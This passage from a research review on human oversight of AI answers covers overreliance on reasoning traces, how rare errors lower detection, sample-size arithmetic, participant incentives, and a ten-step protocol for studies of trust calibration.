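The evidence in their experiment is weaker than this suggests. People found the forcing designs significantly more complex, but the differences in trust and in wanting to use the system were not significant. Only people who enjoy demanding thinking gave the forcing designs significantly lower ratings for trust and for wanting to use the system, and they also benefited most from these designs.

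The researchers also found that people who trusted and liked a system more did worse when the AI was wrong. People who trust an AI are more likely to follow it, including when it is wrong, whatever design they use, so this correlation does not show that a helpful design causes dislike.

Later results are mixed. First-person hedges helped people reject wrong answers but made them less keen to use the system. In the experiment with sources, people caught more errors when answers had only links than when they also had an explanation, but they rated the links-only answers as less well justified. The students in Zhou and colleagues' study, however, gave their highest rating for finding errors to the format that helped them most.

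Vasconcelos and colleagues provide the clearest evidence against a general conflict between what users value and what reduces overreliance. In their last experiment, 76 people could give up part of their pay to get an explanation with the AI's suggestion. They gave up about 19 more credits out of 100 for a highlighted route than for written directions. Written directions had led to more overreliance in the earlier experiments. People also gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted route in a medium-difficulty maze than in an easy one.

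The cost-benefit account can explain why the results differ. Waiting 30 seconds or working out an unstated answer adds effort, while a highlighted route saves it. When people dislike a design that improves their decisions, the extra effort may be the reason. This explanation is plausible but not established, because most designs in these experiments differed in several ways at once.

People may also have paid for the highlighted route mainly because it let them confirm right answers quickly. Ratings and willingness to pay reflect how well a display reveals errors only if people find out which errors they would otherwise have missed, and outside an experiment they often don't.

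## What must a study include to tell warranted trust from unwarranted trust?

In many of the experiments on displayed reasoning, half of the AI's answers were wrong. This gives researchers as many wrong answers to analyse as right ones, but few people would keep using an AI that failed so often. To show whether trust is warranted, a study has to report results separately for right and wrong answers and work out what those results would mean at the error rate people encounter in practice.

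### How the AI's error rate changes the result

In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, people who saw reasoning traces accepted 75% of right answers and 54% of wrong ones. If R and W are these two rates and e is the AI's error rate, false trust (the share of accepted answers that are wrong) is

W × e / [W × e + R × (1 − e)].

The table applies the same two acceptance rates to AIs of different accuracy.

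| AI's accuracy | Accepted answers that are wrong | Answers judged correctly | Judged correctly by accepting everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 42% | 60.5% | 50% |
| 80% | 15% | 69.2% | 80% |
| 95% | 3.7% | 73.6% | 95% |

People do better than they would by accepting every answer when the AI is right half the time, but much worse when it is right 95% of the time. Out of 1,000 answers from the more accurate AI, they would catch 23 of the 50 errors and reject about 238 right answers, or about ten for every error caught. Checking answers this way is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer is more than ten times as bad as rejecting a right one. People would still accept more than half of the errors, so the low share of wrong answers among those they accept (3.7%) doesn't show that they supervise well.

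### What happens when errors are rare

The calculation assumes that people behave the same way at every error rate, which is doubtful. The best evidence comes from visual search, in which people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray of luggage. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in 50% of searches, and 30% when they appeared in 1%.

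*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people were much more inclined to answer that no target was present (g = −1.80, 95% confidence interval −2.14 to −1.46). Their ability to tell targets from other objects did not reliably change (g = 0.13, 95% confidence interval −0.11 to 0.37). The true shift is probably smaller than 1.80, because small studies reported larger shifts than large ones, a common sign that journals publish striking results more readily.

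A similar shift would make people who read reasoning traces miss a much larger share of the AI's errors. Suppose the people in Palod and colleagues' experiment moved to an AI with few errors and began to accept 95% of its right answers. If their discrimination stayed at a d′ of 0.57, they would also accept 86% of its wrong answers, so they would catch 14% of the errors instead of 46%. Part of this shift would be sensible, because the best threshold for accepting an answer is more lenient when errors are rare.

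Supervisors might react less strongly than people searching for targets, because the shift was larger in experiments that told people after each trial whether they had been right, and supervisors seldom find out. Caruso and colleagues also describe classification tasks in which people without feedback did the opposite, including milder cases in a category as it became rarer. Similarly, a reviewer who rarely sees a real error might start to flag harmless oddities. The trace experiments described earlier each used a single error rate, so they cannot show how supervisors react when errors become rarer.

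Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials. Their results point to wandering attention as the main reason people miss rare targets. If the same is true of reading traces, a short session will make supervisors look better than they are.

A second reviewer may help less than expected. If two people each miss 54% of errors independently, only 29% of errors will get past both. But *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) points out that people who work with the same low error rate can develop the same bias, so they may miss the same errors.

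### How many judgments a study needs

Suppose people accept 55% of wrong answers with one display and 45% with another. For an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group must supply about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.1² = 392

independent judgments of wrong answers. Here 0.5 is the average acceptance rate and 0.1 is the difference.

Several judgments by one person are not independent, because some people check nearly everything and others check very little. If each person judges m wrong answers, researchers multiply n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where ρ, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the variation that comes from differences between people. As a rough guide, Biswas and Lin found a ρ of 0.207 for how often users visibly checked or challenged answers within the same conversation. With ρ = 0.2, the requirements are as follows.

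| Wrong answers judged by each person | Judgments per group | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 392 | 392 |
| 4 | 627 | 157 |
| 10 | 1,098 | 110 |
| 50 | 4,234 | 85 |

The study needs at least 78 people per group, however many questions each person answers. Many of the studies described earlier had 12 to 50 people in total. In the last study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 12 people judged 24 wrong outputs with each display. Even if those judgments were independent, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 40 points or more. Palod and colleagues had about 100 wrong-answer judgments per group, enough to detect a difference of about 20 points.

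A study needs far fewer people if everyone uses both displays, because a person's general tendency to accept answers then affects both results equally. With four wrong answers per display, about 79 people would be enough, compared with 314 in two separate groups. This assumes that the new display affects everyone to a similar degree and that using one display does not change how people use the next.

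Showing that a display raises trust only when the AI is right takes more data, because the study must compare the change in trust in right answers (R) with the change in trust in wrong ones (W). To detect a 10-point difference between those changes, a study needs about 785 independent judgments of right answers and 785 of wrong ones in each group.

A study also needs many different errors. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed the hidden defect 8% of the time in one task and 75% of the time in another. Having a thousand people judge the same four errors would give a precise estimate for those four but little information about others.

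Small studies are still useful for finding out how people go wrong. With only 36 participants, Dissanayake and colleagues could trace each missed defect to the point where checking failed, which would be hard with a thousand.

### Planted errors and models' own errors

Planted errors are easy to score, but they may differ from the mistakes models actually make. Using models' own errors is more realistic, though it requires experts to find them first. These errors also tend to occur on hard problems, so people may accept a wrong answer because the problem is too hard for them, regardless of the display.

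The larger obstacle is that models' own errors are rare. If an AI is wrong 5% of the time, collecting 392 judgments of wrong answers requires 7,840 judgments in all. At three minutes each, that is 392 hours of work per group. Researchers therefore raise the error rate, but this may make participants more alert than they would be at work. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people who completed a short block with frequent targets and feedback were more willing to report targets later, when targets were rare again. A practice round with many planted errors could similarly affect a whole session.

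One solution is to run the study at two error rates. A group that sees errors half the time gives a good estimate of discrimination, and a group that sees them 5% or 10% of the time shows how far the threshold moves when errors are rarer.

### What participants gain by checking

*Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies of AI-assisted decisions by crowdworkers, people who do short paid tasks online. Of the 88 that described payment, 47 mentioned both base pay and a bonus, and most of the rest mentioned only base pay. Researchers usually did not explain how they chose the amount.

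Participants who receive flat pay gain nothing by spending time checking an answer, so high acceptance of wrong answers may reflect the pay as much as the display. A bonus for each correct judgment gives them a reason to check, but makes accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one equally costly. If accepting a wrong answer is worse, the study can penalize it more. Suppose participants lose 40 cents for accepting a wrong answer and 10 cents for rejecting a right one. They should then accept an answer only if the chance that it is wrong is below 20%.

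Rewards may not fully offset the difficulty of finding rare targets. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that unequal rewards helped people find rare targets, but a target's frequency had a stronger effect than its reward.

### When the right decision is undefined

Even if researchers know the correct answer, it can be unclear what a participant should have done. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) gives the example of someone who takes an umbrella because a forecast gives a high chance of rain. That was not a bad decision, even if the day turns out dry. Researchers should compare the person's choice with the best choice given what the person knew. They can do this only if participants had enough information to work out the best choice, including how likely each outcome was and how the researchers would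 score each action.

Hullman and colleagues examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions, 39 of which concluded that people's decisions were flawed in some way, for example because they relied on the AI too much. Only 10 of the 39 gave participants enough information in at least one condition. Seven used the same scoring rule both to pay participants and to analyse their answers.

Suppose researchers studying reasoning traces use an AI that is wrong half the time and do not tell participants. A participant who has found chatbots reliable on similar questions accepts every answer. The researchers record this as overreliance, but accepting the answers was reasonable given that experience.

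The argument is strongest against claims that people relied on an AI too much. Hullman and colleagues accept that a well-designed randomised experiment can still show that a display changed people's decisions. A finding that people accept fewer wrong answers with one display than with another is still valid, although participants' different guesses about the error rate make it less precise.

Some researchers object that real decisions have no stated scoring rule, and that explaining one could confuse participants. Hullman answers in a blog post, *In the real world people have goals and beliefs* (2023), that these objections do not resolve how to interpret participants' responses. Participants do not bring their everyday goals into an experiment, so leaving the goal vague does not make the experiment realistic.

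Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, agree that studies often leave the decision underspecified, but they reject the proposed standard as too narrow. They describe a hiker who asks an AI which of two paths is shorter as a storm approaches. The AI answers correctly and the hiker takes the shorter path, but it has no shelter, and the hiker slips on wet ground and is injured. The hiker was right to trust the answer, but may have needed to ask about shelter or whether to turn back. Benk and Sokol argue that in many real decisions people work out their goals and options as they go, so a standard that requires a fixed problem excludes the cases of most interest.

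Medicine has similar cases. A reader who had studied deteriorating hospital patients commented on Hullman's blog post about the paper, *minimum criteria for studies evaluating human decision making* (2024). The reader wrote that the truth is hard to define in such cases, partly because nobody knows what would have happened under different treatment.

Benk and Sokol identify a gap, but they offer no measure to replace correctness, and they acknowledge that judging the process instead of the outcome is difficult. Hullman and colleagues' standard is better for closed questions, such as how many years ago Hubble was launched. For open tasks, researchers could ask participants to write down their requirements before seeing the AI's work, have experts score the work against those requirements, and record any later changes to the list. This would have helped with the aquarium task, where participants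 disagreed about which ticket price to use.

### Who takes part, and for how long

Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies of appropriate reliance. Twenty used novices, and two used people with experience of the field or of AI. Seven of the 22 simulated the AI.

Programming expertise can matter a great deal. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, so regular users of a tool are not necessarily good at supervising it.

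Experts may still become less watchful when errors are rare. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between novices and professionals in how far their threshold shifted, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence that trained radiologists and airport screeners also miss targets more often when they are rare. A study with novices may therefore underestimate how well experts recognise errors but still measure the effect of rarity accurately.

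Most experiments last a single session, too short for people to form habits. One person interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues checked an AI's work closely at first but stopped once it seemed to be doing a good job. Participants in the team's main experiment improved instead, fixing 28% of hidden defects in the first half and 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had done. The feedback may have made them more careful, or they may have improved with practice. Only a study that follows people for weeks can show which of these changes lasts.

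### When developers test their own tools

In many of the interface studies, developers tested their own interface. They choose the tasks, the errors and the display they compare it with, and these choices can favour their tool unintentionally. In the Vis-CoT study, for example, users of the ordinary display had no way to correct a mistake. Participants who guess which display is new may also rate it generously. Developers do publish unfavourable results, such as PaperTrail's lower usability, so their involvement is no reason to dismiss a study.

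The best safeguards are to register the analysis in advance and have someone else choose the errors. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives 33 guidelines for experiments that randomly assign people to use AI or not, including some on transparency and making results repeatable.

### What real conversations can show

Unlike laboratory experiments, Biswas and Lin's study covers people who asked their own questions and did not know that anyone would study how carefully they checked the answers. Its records come from conversations that users shared publicly or agreed to release. Users visibly questioned 28.7% of checkable answers, and these were concentrated in certain conversations. Among conversations with at least five checkable answers, the tenth with the most questioning had rates above 70%.

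In the same study, the ratio of challenges to acceptances was 28% higher (95% confidence interval 24% to 33%) when the record contained a reasoning trace, after adjusting for the topic, the model and other factors. The trace may have helped users spot mistakes, but people may also have chosen reasoning models for questions they were more willing to argue about. The records don't show whether anyone read the trace, and the balance between asking for support and disputing the answer went in opposite directions in the two collections of conversations.

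The main limitation is that Biswas and Lin did not know which answers were right. Suppose 10% were wrong. Users could have reached the same overall rate by questioning every wrong answer and 21% of the right ones, or by questioning 28.7% of each. They would be distinguishing wrong answers from right ones very well in the first case, but not at all in the second.

Experiments, by contrast, can show whether a display causes people to reject more wrong answers, but not how often people would read it unprompted. Researchers could narrow the gap between the two kinds of study by having experts mark a random sample of answers from real use as right or wrong. If 10% are wrong, a sample of 4,000 would contain about 400 wrong answers, enough to usefully compare how often users question right and wrong answers.

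### A protocol

A researcher who wants to know whether a display brings trust closer to accuracy could proceed as follows.

1. **Define the decision.** State what participants can do with each answer, and how much worse it is to accept a wrong answer than to reject a right one.
2. **Collect the answers.** Use one model for all displays. Include many different errors of its own, marked by experts, and some planted ones, including omissions, with clean versions for comparison. Include some right answers with faulty steps.
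3. **Choose a fair comparison.** Randomly assign people to the answer alone, the ordinary display or the new one, with the same information and the same ability to make corrections.
4. **Use two error rates.** Make half of the answers wrong for some participants and 5% to 10% wrong for others, and tell each group its rate.
5. **Pay for good judgments.** Use the costs from step 1 for both the bonus and the analysis, and explain them with an example.
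6. **Set the sample size in advance.** Base it on the smallest difference that would matter, and allow for repeated judgments by the same person.
7. **Record each decision first.** Ask people to accept or reject each answer and state their confidence. Leave questions about trust, distrust and usability until the end.
8. **Recruit the people who would do the job.** Bring some of them back over several weeks at the low error rate.
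9. **Register the analysis and publish the counts.** Report how many right and wrong answers people accepted with each display and at each error rate.
10. **Decide beforehand what counts as success.** The display should raise d′ at both error rates and lower the total cost of mistakes at the low one. A higher trust score alone should not count.
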